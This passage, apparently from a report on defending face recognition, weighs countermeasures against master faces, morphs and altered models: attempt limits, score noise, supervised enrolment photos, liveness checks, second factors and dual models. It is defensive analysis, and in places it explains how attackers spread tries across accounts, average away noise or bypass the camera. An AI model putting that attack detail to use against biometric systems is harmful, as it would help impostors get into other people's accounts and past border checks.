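A limit on attempts is most useful when the attacker does not know the victim. In Paik and colleagues' test at an FMR of 0.01%, cutting the limit from 30 to five reduced the chance of a match with crafted faces by about three quarters on ElasticFace and by more than four fifths on the commercial service. A limit does not stop someone with a face that matches four chosen colleagues, because that attacker needs only one attempt on each account.

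Limits on attempts also need to apply across accounts. Otherwise, an attacker could try a master face that matches 0.1% of people once on each of 1,000 accounts and expect to open about one of them. The limits can lock out users whose appearance has changed, because all their tries may fail for the same reason. These users need another way in, which an attacker may also try.

Paik and colleagues suggested adding noise to the returned scores but did not test this. Even noise that made the scores useless to the attacker would leave them with faces made on another model. On ElasticFace at an FMR of 0.01%, it could therefore reduce the attack's success by about 80% with five faces but only 30% with 30. Noise would also cause wrong decisions for customers who set their own thresholds, unless the service made the match decision before adding it. If the service drew new noise for each request, an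 attacker could average it away by repeating the same comparison.

### Better photographs on file

Taking the enrolment photograph under supervision keeps out most morphs and also makes it hard to wear a printed patch unnoticed. A 2019 European Union regulation recommends that member states consider this for identity cards. Only a few had adopted the practice by 2024, according to Ibsen and colleagues. The change takes years to have its full effect because documents with older photographs stay in use until they expire. Applicants have to appear in person, and the authority needs staff and cameras.

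An operator who cannot replace old photographs could add a new one taken under supervision and require a match with both. If the old photograph is a morph, a stranger who matches it would almost always fail to match the new one. The false non-match rate (FNMR) could at most double, for example from 1% to 2%.

Storing several photographs of each person can also increase the risk if a match with any one of them is enough, because a crafted face then has more chances to succeed. Averaging the photographs is safer, but it helps the attacker as well as the user. If five photographs have a cosine of 0.7 with each other, another photograph of the same person has a cosine of about 0.80 with their average. The operator can raise the threshold in proportion, but an attacker's photograph of that person gets the same increase in cosine. The attacker can therefore match the same number of people as before,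 unless they have the exact photographs that the system stores.

### Detecting fakes at the camera

Nguyen and colleagues recommended in 2020 that camera-based systems check for printed or displayed faces. In their 2021 experiment, which had no such check, printed and displayed master faces matched more people than ordinary faces did in 19 of 24 tests. Those printed on plain paper did so in every test, and those on glossy photo paper, which reflects light, did so least often. The printed and displayed master faces matched 8% to 21% of people, compared with about 10% for ordinary faces and 15% to 21% for the original master face image files.

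Detectors would stop some of these copies, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that detectors often fail on kinds of fake they were not trained on. They can also reject honest users. One liveness check in an earlier experiment seems to have rejected about 4% of ordinary live faces, far more than the extra rejections caused by the strict threshold on any model with angular margins. An attacker who uploads a file or feeds it directly into the software bypasses the camera.

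### A second factor and a second model

If a staff portal also requires a badge or a code from the employee's phone, an outsider with a covering point needs one of those too. The extra check adds a step to each login and locks out people who lose their badge or phone. It does not help when the account holder is an accomplice. At a border, the passport is already a second factor, but in the morph attack the friend hands it over.

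To detect altered models, an operator can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file when it arrives and check it each time the system starts. The check costs almost nothing and reveals an intruder's later edits, but not changes the supplier made before delivery.

A second model from another supplier offers some protection in that case. At a passport gate, both models should have to accept the traveller, because if one model merged two people, the other would still distinguish them. For a watch list, either model should be able to raise the alarm, because a person shattered in one would still be recognisable with the other. The gate's false rejection rate and the watch list's false alarm rate could each rise to the sum of the two models' rates. Requiring both models to accept also makes crafted faces harder to produce, although attackers with access to both models have already made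 images that fool two at once.
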